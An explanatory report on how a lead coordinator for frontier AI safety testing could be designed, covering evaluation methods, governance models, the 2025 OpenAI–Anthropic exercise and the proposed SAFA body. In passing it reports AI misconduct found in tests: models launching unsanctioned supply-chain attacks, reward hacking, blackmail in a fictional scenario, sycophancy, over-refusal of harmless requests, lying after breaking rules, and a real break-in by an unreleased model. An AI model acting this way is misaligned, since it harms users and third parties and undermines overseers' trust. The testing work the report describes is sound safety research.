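# Designating a lead coordinator for AI safety testing across competing developers

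## What a lead coordinator does and who tests frontier AI models now

A lead coordinator for AI safety testing is a body that organises tests of AI models across several testing organisations and competing developers, the companies that train and release the models. Developers test their frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, before release and often afterwards, looking for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. Government institutes and independent organisations test some of the same models. As of December 2026, no single body organises all of this work. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the developers, each with its own framework.

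A government that names a lead for AI testing may mean an office that can delay a product launch, or one that does little more than receive messages. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what the testing involves.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator is the group that runs the test, and it may be inside the developer, in government or outside both. One example of an evaluation is a test of whether a new model could help a criminal break into a company's computer network.

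The evaluator starts by choosing a risk and turning it into a question that a test can answer. "Is the model a cyber threat?" is too vague, but "Can the model, working alone, get from an ordinary office laptop to the customer database?" is specific enough. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also recommended starting with a clearly defined question about the behaviour under test, according to Kumari's summary of its research paper of 13 November 2026. The wording matters because a model's ability and its conduct are separate things. The laptop question tests ability, whereas a test published in September 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, examined conduct. It found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (break-ins through software or suppliers that the target trusts) more often than earlier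 OpenAI models did.

The evaluator next prepares the tasks. For network attacks, evaluators build a cyber range, a practice network for the model to attack. The AI Security Institute tested seven language models on two custom-built ranges in March 2026. Suppose the range in the example has a laptop at one end, a database at the other and ten obstacles between them. The evaluator has to keep the solution out of the model's reach. If the tasks appeared in the model's training data, the model may pass by recognising them, and if the answers are stored somewhere in the test environment, it may find those instead of solving the tasks.

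Then the evaluator has to obtain the model. Before release, only the developer has it, so an outside evaluator has to ask for access. Testing at this stage is called pre-deployment testing. The evaluator and developer also have to settle which version will be tested and whether its safeguards will be on. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could achieve, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections. Once an open-weight model is released, evaluators can download it without permission, but by then any dangerous capabilities it has are available to everyone else too.

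The next step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. In the example, the evaluator might give the model a command line, standard hacking software, a place to keep notes and plenty of computing time. A model that makes no progress on a bare prompt can do much better with these, so an evaluator who skimps on them will report that the model is safer than it is.

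Scoring a network attack test is fairly easy, because the model either reached the database or did not, but a few runs give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. If it succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the observed rate is 30%, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 11% to about 60%. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to roughly 22% to 40%. Because runs cost money, the AI Security Institute released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is already precise or stable enough.

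Other tests are harder to mark. Developers increasingly use a second AI model to judge whether a model gave a dangerous answer in a long conversation. Kumari relays Anthropic's caution that such a judge may pass a response containing harmful information because it also contains a warning. Checking only the end result can also miss mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher who co-wrote a paper on testing AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own), told the Associated Press that an agent can book a flight correctly despite making a huge mistake along the way (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

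The evaluator then has to interpret the score. A 30% success rate on a practice network with no human defenders does not show that the model could steal from a bank that has them, but it may well show that the model has passed a level its predecessor could not reach, or one at which the developer had promised stronger safeguards. Finally, the evaluator writes a report for the developer, a government, the public or some combination of these. A useful report includes the model version, the state of the safeguards, the tools and the number of runs, since another evaluator cannot repeat the test without them.

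### Five jobs that go by the name of "lead"

Each of those steps is something a lead might organise, do itself or leave alone. In practice the word covers five jobs.

The lightest role for a lead coordinator is single point of contact, the office a developer writes to when it has a model to test, instead of dealing with half a dozen agencies separately. A slightly larger role is convener, which brings the testing bodies together to compare notes but has no authority over them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a forum of this kind for government institutes. The British institute shares its testing practice with other countries' bodies there, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026).

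The body that sets the methods decides which tasks to test, how much elicitation to use and what counts as a pass. This job has more influence than it appears to, because even the number of attempts allowed partly determines the result. The methods also have to be published before others can follow them. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. An outside evaluator therefore could not have followed the method.

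A tester runs evaluations with its own staff and equipment. The remaining job is that of the decision-maker, which decides whether a bad result requires the developer to fix the model, delay it or restrict who can use it, or requires no action. Most people probably imagine this job when they hear that somebody is "in charge" of AI testing.

A body could do only the first of these jobs, serving as the point of contact. For example, a government might announce a Model Testing Desk, with three staff, to "lead" AI safety testing. A developer tells the Desk that it will release a new model in six weeks and would welcome outside tests. The Desk forwards the letter to a university group and a defence laboratory, and each agrees its own terms with the developer. The university group gives the model one attempt per task and finds nothing alarming. The laboratory allows fifty attempts and finds a working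 attack. Nobody has brought the two groups together, so neither learns of the other's result. Both send their reports to the Desk, which has no one able to repeat either test and no rule on which method counts. The Desk passes the reports to the developer, which releases the model on the planned day.

The Desk did its job properly, getting every letter to the right people. A newspaper could truthfully call it the country's lead body for AI testing, even though it convened nobody, set no method, ran no test and had no say over the release.

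### Who does the testing in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the White House in September 2026. The list of signatories is a fair guide to the main American developers. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Google's laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta makes Muse. SpaceX owns the business that makes Grok. That business was called xAI, then SpaceXAI, and in October 2026 Elon Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Nvidia is better known for making chips on which many developers train their models. Other important developers have not signed the accord, including Chinese companies such as Z.ai, which released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

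The developers' internal teams have the earliest access to models and do much of the testing. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review under its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind runs automated tests alongside manual red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic, by Kumari's account, wants evaluators to judge whole conversations and to fail a model if any response is inappropriate. Internal teams can find a weakness during training, while there is still time to change the model, but outside testers seldom get that chance.

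Independent evaluators include METR, a non-profit organisation in California known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete by itself, and Apollo Research, founded in London, which tests models for deception and for hiding their aims from the people overseeing them. Some outside evaluators run a single test, while embedded evaluators have continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and internal models. Both work by invitation, and the Associated Press points out that the large developers can limit outside firms' access and do without their evaluations. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories of the accord had also agreed to hire one external auditor each by the end of December to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

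The American government institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* used the name CAISI when it proposed enlarging the institute. In autumn 2026 the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump signed an order in late September telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar notes that, for now, the order defines the new term as the same technology that the old one covered in law.

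CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. Its mandate is much broader than the invented Desk's. It is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, helping write guidelines, and coordinating with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. These tasks cover four of the five jobs, although CAISSI sets methods only as guidance, and NIST lists no power over releases.

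Other American offices besides CAISSI work in this field. The White House produced the August testing framework and negotiates with the companies over the accord. In October, Trump announced a White House Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, which has 120 days to recommend a federal policy. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

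That counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tests leading models before and after release. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In July the Prime Minister moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). He has since offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation and asked them to work with it on new standards (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, December). The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

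The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is in a different legal position because it supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, demand access to it and fine a developer that refuses.

### Three questions for anyone designing a lead

Anyone who sets out to coordinate this many bodies has three questions to settle. The first is whether testing needs a single lead, or whether several bodies should each lead on the part they know best, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The second is who decides and who is only consulted, meaning that the deciding body must hear them first but still makes the decision. The answer can differ from one step of an evaluation to the next. For example, a developer might have a say over who handles its model but not over how to score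 it. The third is whether taking part should be voluntary or compulsory.

If a developer is free to withhold its model, a lead coordinator can decide on consequences only as long as the developer cooperates. A lead that knows this may choose gentler tests than it otherwise would.

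## Deciding whether the testing needs a single lead

Developers and evaluators already test frontier models without anyone in charge, so anyone proposing a lead has to show that having one would improve the testing. Much of the argument for a lead is that no single evaluator can see the waste and gaps in current testing. The main objection is that a lead's mistakes can affect every model at once.

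### What goes wrong without a lead

Suppose there are ten risks worth testing, and five evaluators each pick three without consulting the others. If they pick at random, the chance that all five miss a given risk is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. On average, between one and two of the ten risks go untested while the evaluators test others two or three times. Real evaluators do not pick at random, and this probably leaves more risks untested, because several of them will choose a risk that is in the news or easy to score. If somebody kept a shared list, the same fifteen tests could cover all ten risks and leave five for second opinions.

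Even when two evaluators test the same risk, their results may not be comparable, as with the two groups that reported to the invented Model Testing Desk. Developers' own tests may not be comparable either, because of the separate frameworks that Kumari described, so "low risk" may not mean the same thing at two companies.

Outside evaluators may not be able to make the comparison either. Evaluators and developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express. The aim is to keep trade secrets from reaching rivals. Under such a rule, anyone comparing two developers would have to work from separate reports.

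According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, which lets a developer pick the gentlest evaluator. Suppose there are two honest evaluators, a thorough one who finds a dangerous flaw nine times in ten and a hurried one who finds it three times in ten. A developer that hires the hurried one has a 70% chance of a clean report without pressuring anyone, and it may have chosen that evaluator only because it was cheaper or available sooner. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer has shopped around, since they do not see the evaluations it decided against.

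### How many agreements a hub saves

A lead would also reduce the number of agreements needed on access, secrecy and the handling of results. If six developers each sign with all five evaluators, they need 30 agreements, but if all eleven organisations sign once with a lead, they need only 11. Adding a seventh developer would require five more agreements without a lead and one more with a lead.

These figures overstate the hub's advantage, because developers may not want all five evaluators. If each works with two, there are only 12 bilateral agreements, and the hub saves one. The saving is large only when many developers want many evaluators. A hub agreement is also harder to write, because its terms have to suit every organisation that will rely on them, and one company's lawyers can delay everyone else.

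### What a lead can make worse

A lead that sets the method for everyone can cancel the benefit of having several evaluators. Suppose three evaluators work independently and each has a 0.6 chance of finding a given flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the chance that at least one finds it is 0.936.

Now suppose the lead gives all three the same tasks, tools and scoring rule, and they end up with the same blind spots. Whenever one misses the flaw, the others miss it too, so the two extra evaluations add expense but leave the chance of finding the flaw at 0.6.

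Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose the evaluators' shared method cannot reveal 20% of flaws, and each evaluator has a 75% chance of finding any of the rest, independently of the others. Each still finds 60% of all flaws (0.8 × 0.75). Together the three find about 79%, and adding more evaluators never raises the total above 80%, because finding the remaining flaws takes a different method.

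A single lead is also easier to pressure. A developer that dislikes a test, or a politician who wants good news about a national champion, has to persuade one office instead of five. No public evidence shows that the American institute's informal reporting to the White House has changed a test result, but if the institute set the method for every evaluator, any change to that method would affect all of them.

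A lead may cause delays if it does the testing itself or has to approve each release. Suppose it needs three weeks per model and can handle only one at a time, while six developers each release a model every quarter. The lead then gets 18 weeks of work every 13 weeks. After a year it is 20 weeks behind and has to hire more people, shorten its tests or allow models to be released untested.

### Logistics and methods are separate choices

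A lead can reduce the number of contracts, while the blind spots come from evaluators sharing tasks, tools and scoring. A lead could therefore negotiate a standard access agreement for everyone and let evaluators design their own tests, which would keep both the 11 agreements and the 0.936 chance of detecting a problem. If it instead imposed one test and left everyone to negotiate separately, there would be 30 agreements and a 0.6 chance of detection. A proposal to "coordinate testing" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the lead will coordinate logistics, methods or both.

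Results are harder to compare when testers use separate methods. A single evaluator can address this by running the same tests on many developers' models, and it doesn't have to be appointed by a government. The testing company Gray Swan does this with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 indicators of risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a TechCrunch article of December 2026, gives results for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%.

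Google did best on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measured how often an attacker could take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time. Argon and 3.8 Flash are different models, which may explain some of the contrast, but a lead that required only one of these tests would have given the public a very incomplete view of Google's models.

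### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

In the summer of 2025 two competing developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models without a lead. They published the results in parallel on 27 August. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped to arrange the exchange. Both companies used the public API, the connection that customers' software uses to send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The models were already on sale, so this was not pre-deployment testing.

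Anthropic's team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the main tool, an auditing agent built on Claude. The agent simulated a user, made up unusual situations and held long conversations to test how the other model would behave. Another copy of Claude then scored the behaviour, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. The scores for helping with misuse were based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

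The team concluded that, overall, o3 and o4-mini were aligned at least as well as Anthropic's own models, though o4-mini did worse on some measures, including misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying. They gave detailed help with requests such as planning terrorist attacks, usually after a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate fictional scenario that gave the model a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

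In one test of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, OpenAI (2025) hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. In another test, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 disguised versions. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and attributed most of the gap to errors by the automatic grader.

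The models differed most clearly on factual questions they had to answer without looking anything up. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of them, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini attempted far more and made up more answers. OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research on 13 simulated tasks in which a model could break a rule and then lie about it. It ran each task 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

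The exercise supports keeping several methods. On most of Anthropic's tests, o3 looked like the best behaved of OpenAI's models, yet OpenAI's factual tests showed how often it made things up. Results also differed somewhat between Anthropic's own tools. When a second auditing agent investigated each model 50 times, mostly in short conversations, o3 no longer looked better than the Claude 4 models. OpenAI also welcomed Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and other odd behaviour because they covered areas it had not prioritised itself. None of these results measure how often a second evaluator catches a flaw that the first one missed, so we can't use them to determine whether 0.936 or 0.6 is closer to the truth.

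The exercise does not rank the two companies either, and both warned against reading it that way. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic could not include o3-pro, which did not work with its software, or use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. It also altered the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their rates cannot be compared with those of the other models. OpenAI developed nearly all its rule-breaking scenarios against its own smaller models, and some of its other tests replayed conversations that specialists had written to defeat particular OpenAI models. Each company also knew its own models better than its rival's.

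The companies gave different accounts of how much work the tests took. OpenAI found them fairly easy to run, but wanted more standard testing software and thought government institutes could help with that. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the work took a lot of organising, and they expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought publishing the test materials for anyone to use would be an easier way to expand testing.

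### Whether anyone has repeated it

There is no public record of a second exercise. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, hoped joint testing would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. But shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

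The companies tried again in early 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published that September, reported talks on a binding contract. Korean broadcaster SBS's account of the story, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, adds that each company would have had API access to the other's commercially available models and kept none of the other's data. One person who knew of the talks could not say whether the companies had concluded the deal before July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into other companies' systems. Both companies declined to comment.

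Other accounts differ on what happened next. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote as if the talks were ongoing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a summary of the reporting that said the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The Information's headline and SBS's dates both put the talks in the past, so Rai's version is probably wrong, but Ehsan's is third-hand. In any case, a pact limited to commercial models would not have covered the unreleased model behind the July break-in.

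La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that in September 2026 Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies test one another's models before release. It also reported that he said his rivals had not accepted. Eight companies form 28 pairs and nine form 36, so the scheme would need either many contracts or a hub.

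Ehsan argues that a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning creates evidence against itself, so the first company to join takes on a legal risk that those outside avoid. He also warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer. If he is right, the contracts might not be the hardest part, and a lead that only handled paperwork would not be enough to persuade the developers to join.

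### The case for several overlapping authorities

The political economist Elinor Ostrom gave reasons to think that overlapping authorities can work well. She used the term "polycentric governance" for an arrangement in which several independent authorities work on the same problem and adjust to one another. Some of her early evidence came from the 1970s, when she and her colleagues compared policing in neighbourhoods in and around Indianapolis. They found that small suburban departments served residents at least as well as the much larger city force, and often better.

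In AI testing, the argument is that several authorities will try different methods and can learn from one another's successes. If one loses its budget or gives in to pressure, the others carry on, whereas a single lead would have no backup. The British institute could keep testing models even if the American one stopped, and a developer that persuaded one of them to drop a test would still have to deal with the other.

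The reply is that overlap helps only if someone notices the gaps. People in Indianapolis could tell when no patrol car came, and they could complain or compare their police service with that of friends in the next suburb. The public has no similar way to know that five evaluators have all skipped the same biological risk.

The figure of 0.936 has the same weakness. It is the chance that at least one of three evaluators finds the flaw, which is useful only if that evaluator's report reaches someone who will act on it. Suppose the developer receives all three reports and publishes only the most favourable. The public then learns of the flaw only if all three evaluators found it, which has a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. With a single evaluator that always published, the chance would be 0.6. Independent evaluators therefore need a modest form of lead, somebody who keeps track of who is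 testing what and collects all the results, including the bad ones.

### Which functions to centralise

It makes sense to centralise each function for which a second, separately run version would add only cost or confusion. If a second version might find something the first missed, it makes sense to leave that function to several bodies.

| Function | What a second version would add | Arrangement |
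|---|---|---|
| Access agreements and schedules | More contracts and clashing dates | One lead |
| List of risks and who is testing each | Doubt about which list is complete | One lead, with the list open to correction |
| Format of reports | Results that are harder to compare | One lead |
| Collecting results | A safeguard if the lead sits on a bad result | One lead, with copies to another body |
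| Designing tests and elicitation | Flaws that the first method cannot reveal | Several evaluators |
| Scoring | Mistakes by the first grader | The evaluator, with a second one checking a sample |
| Tests for comparing developers | A second set of scores that may not match the first | One small common set, beside the evaluators' own tests |

Two of the rows centralise a function but keep a check on it. Whether a function needs a check depends on who would notice if the lead did the job badly. Developers will complain about a clumsy access agreement within days, but a risk missing from the list might go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt. Outsiders therefore need to be able to see the list and object.

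The size of the field matters as well. Two developers and two evaluators need four agreements with or without a hub, and they can probably track them in a shared spreadsheet. With six developers and five evaluators, coordination is likely to need at least one dedicated person.

The three staff of the Model Testing Desk could do everything the table assigns to a lead, except perhaps the common tests. They would have received the university's and the defence laboratory's reports in the same format, each with the number of attempts. They could then have seen that one group had allowed a single attempt and the other fifty, and told both about the working attack before the model came out.

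## Choosing the lead: government body, developers' consortium or independent organisation

Some organisation has to employ the people who keep the list of risks, arrange access to the models and collect the results. The job could go to one of the developers, a body the developers set up together, an independent organisation or a government office. The developers know the models best, but they have the most to lose from a bad result.

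### Three ways to run a group of organisations

Public administration researchers studied this question long before frontier AI, mostly in health and social services. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) describes three ways to run a network of three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal alongside their own goals.

Under shared governance, the members decide together and no separate office acts for them. Under a lead organisation, one member coordinates the network while taking part in its ordinary work, as a hospital might in a local health network. A network administrative organisation is a separate body whose only task is to run the network. It can be one person or an office with a director, staff and a board, and either a government or the members can set it up. Provan and Kenis mention two networks of wood-processing companies, each run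 by a non-profit that did not process wood itself.

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 could use any of these three forms. They could agree on tests at a monthly meeting of their representatives (shared governance), ask Google DeepMind to organise the testing for all six (a lead organisation), or pay for a new office that builds no models (an administrative organisation). Provan and Kenis use "lead organisation" only for a member of the network, while a lead coordinator could be any of the three.

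### Four conditions applied to six rivals

According to Provan and Kenis, the best form depends on trust, the number of members, agreement on goals and the need for common skills.

The choice depends partly on how many of the members trust one another. Shared governance among six companies needs trust in most of the 15 pairs they form. An administrative organisation needs a moderate amount of trust, because the members have to supervise it together. A lead organisation can work with less, provided that every member trusts the lead. There is little trust among the developers. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon after their 2025 exchange, and the pact they discussed in 2026 would have covered only one of the 15 pairs. Low trust therefore favours a lead organisation, but it is hard to think of a developer to which the other five would give an unreleased model.

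Each new member creates more relationships to manage. Provan and Kenis suggest, as a rough guide, that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, though they expect networks with widespread trust to cope with more. Six developers are at the edge of that range. Adding five evaluators makes eleven organisations and 55 pairwise relationships, which is too many for a monthly meeting to handle well.

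Shared governance needs a lot of agreement on goals, and an administrative organisation needs a fair amount. A lead organisation can work with less because it makes decisions that the members could not settle themselves. How much the members agree depends on which developers take part. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may agree enough to support an administrative organisation, but including Meta would make agreement harder. Even companies that all want safe models may disagree about which test score counts as a failure.

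A network as a whole needs some skills that its individual members may lack, such as checking quality, settling conflicts and dealing with funders. AI testing needs many of these skills. Every large developer employs people who can write a cyberattack test, but somebody also has to schedule the tests, protect access to unreleased models and deal with several governments. This favours a separate organisation with its own staff.

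An administrative organisation seems the best fit for the developers. The number of organisations and the skills required favour it, as does agreement on goals if the membership is narrow. Low trust is the main obstacle. Provan and Kenis also expect this form to favour stability over flexibility, which could be a problem because test methods go out of date quickly. They add that a network has fewer ways to change its governance once it has centralised, so it may be wise to begin with a small office and a narrow task.

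The theory is more useful for listing what to consider when choosing a lead than for predicting which form will work. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a 2023 review of 184 empirical studies by van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, reported that systematic evidence on which form works under which conditions was still missing. Of those studies, 77 examined a single case and 142 used data from one point in time. The most common field was health and social work, where organisations such as clinics do not usually fear that others will copy their main product, as competing AI developers may.

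### A lead chosen from among competitors: REACH

REACH, the European Union's main chemical safety law, provides a working example of a lead organisation for competitors. It requires a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and the company may not sell the substance without registration. Several companies often make the same substance, and if each ran its own safety studies they would waste money and laboratory animals.

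Under Article 11 of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, companies registering the same substance file much of the safety data jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the hazard classification, the summaries of safety studies and any proposals for further tests, with the others' agreement. Each company separately files its own details, including how much it produces and what the substance is used for, so the lead registrant doesn't need to see its competitors' production figures.

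The companies have to share costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If they cannot agree on how to split the cost of a study, they pay equal shares. Suppose three companies share a study that cost €300,000, paying €100,000 each. If a fourth joins, it pays €75,000 and each of the original three gets €25,000 back. A company pays only for data that its own registration requires. Registering a smaller volume requires fewer studies, so a small importer might owe nothing for this one.

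A company can opt out of some or all of the joint data if joint filing would cost it disproportionately more, if joint filing would reveal commercially sensitive information and probably cause substantial harm, or if the company disagrees with the lead registrant about which data to submit. It must explain its reasons in its filing. Under European Commission rules adopted in 2016, it must also remain part of the same registration while submitting its own data.

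Many of the disputes were about money. Companies that joined later usually bought a "letter of access", which let them rely on the existing data. Some of them, often small firms, complained that the price was too high or came with no breakdown. To address this, the 2016 rules required data-sharing agreements to itemise costs, justify administrative charges and include a way to reimburse members. If negotiations still fail, the newcomer can go to the Agency, which examines whether each side made every effort to agree. The Agency does not set the price, but it can let the newcomer refer to the studies, and the owner can then claim a share of the cost in a national court.

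Frontier developers could copy much of this. One of them could organise the building of a cyber range, bill the others for their shares and leave each to report its own results. The opt-out for disagreement would be particularly useful, because a developer that thought the common test was poor could submit a different one.

But makers of the same chemical can share a result, whereas AI developers have to test each model separately, so they would save money only by sharing methods and equipment. REACH also works because a company that opts out of the joint filing still has to provide the data, but a developer that opted out of a voluntary AI scheme could provide nothing.

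### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members fund this non-profit and control its board, while an executive director and staff do the daily work. In Provan and Kenis's terms it is an administrative organisation, although a fairly modest one.

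The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as how to assess dangerous capabilities and what a developer's safety framework should contain. It also helped create a fund for outside safety research, which launched with more than $10 million. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

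This work makes the Forum a convener and, through its reports, an adviser on methods. It can help two companies discover that they define "high risk" differently, but it has no legal power to make either run a test or delay a release. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information, cites an unnamed person who had worked with the Forum. That person doubted that setting up such organisations necessarily solves the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new one to answer public concern.

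### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The same report described plans for a stronger body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he proposed an American-led organisation that would examine frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. He wanted industry to provide most of the money, so that the body could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but is still Google DeepMind's chair, according to *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026).

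On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites unnamed people who said the three companies had been talking since before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September.

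Most of what is known about the design also rests on unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight, hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, and had tentatively chosen the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Other outlets repeated the story, but this is not independent confirmation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) states that its publisher, The Next Web, had not verified the report.

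The authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also work out what the developers' existing voluntary promises require in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. 李 adds that it would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need an evaluation. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members wanted it to because they thought the American government institute lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

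The working group had reportedly considered candidates for its chief executive from both American parties' administrations, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who led President Biden's science office. The reported candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the American institute and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. By 李's account, nobody had formally approached some of the people on the list, so it is better evidence of the kind of person the companies wanted than of who would serve. The list also shows how small the field is, since Barnes, if she took the post while still running METR, would be advising a body that decides whether evaluators like METR are qualified.

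The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan writes that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. These explanations could both be true. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to find consensus in the industry before it would get involved. If that is still its position, Meta and Nvidia can delay government oversight by continuing to disagree.

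Critics have been more willing to be named. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety, but the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

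Gomez has a point about costs. If the authority's requirements added $5 million to the cost of each model, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of its revenue on meeting them for one model, while a developer with $100 million would spend 5%. The authority could exempt smaller companies, and the working group reportedly did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of evaluations. But these exclusions would leave out some capable models, including some that anyone can download. The authority would need a threshold based on what a model can do, and its founders would have an interest in where that threshold was set.

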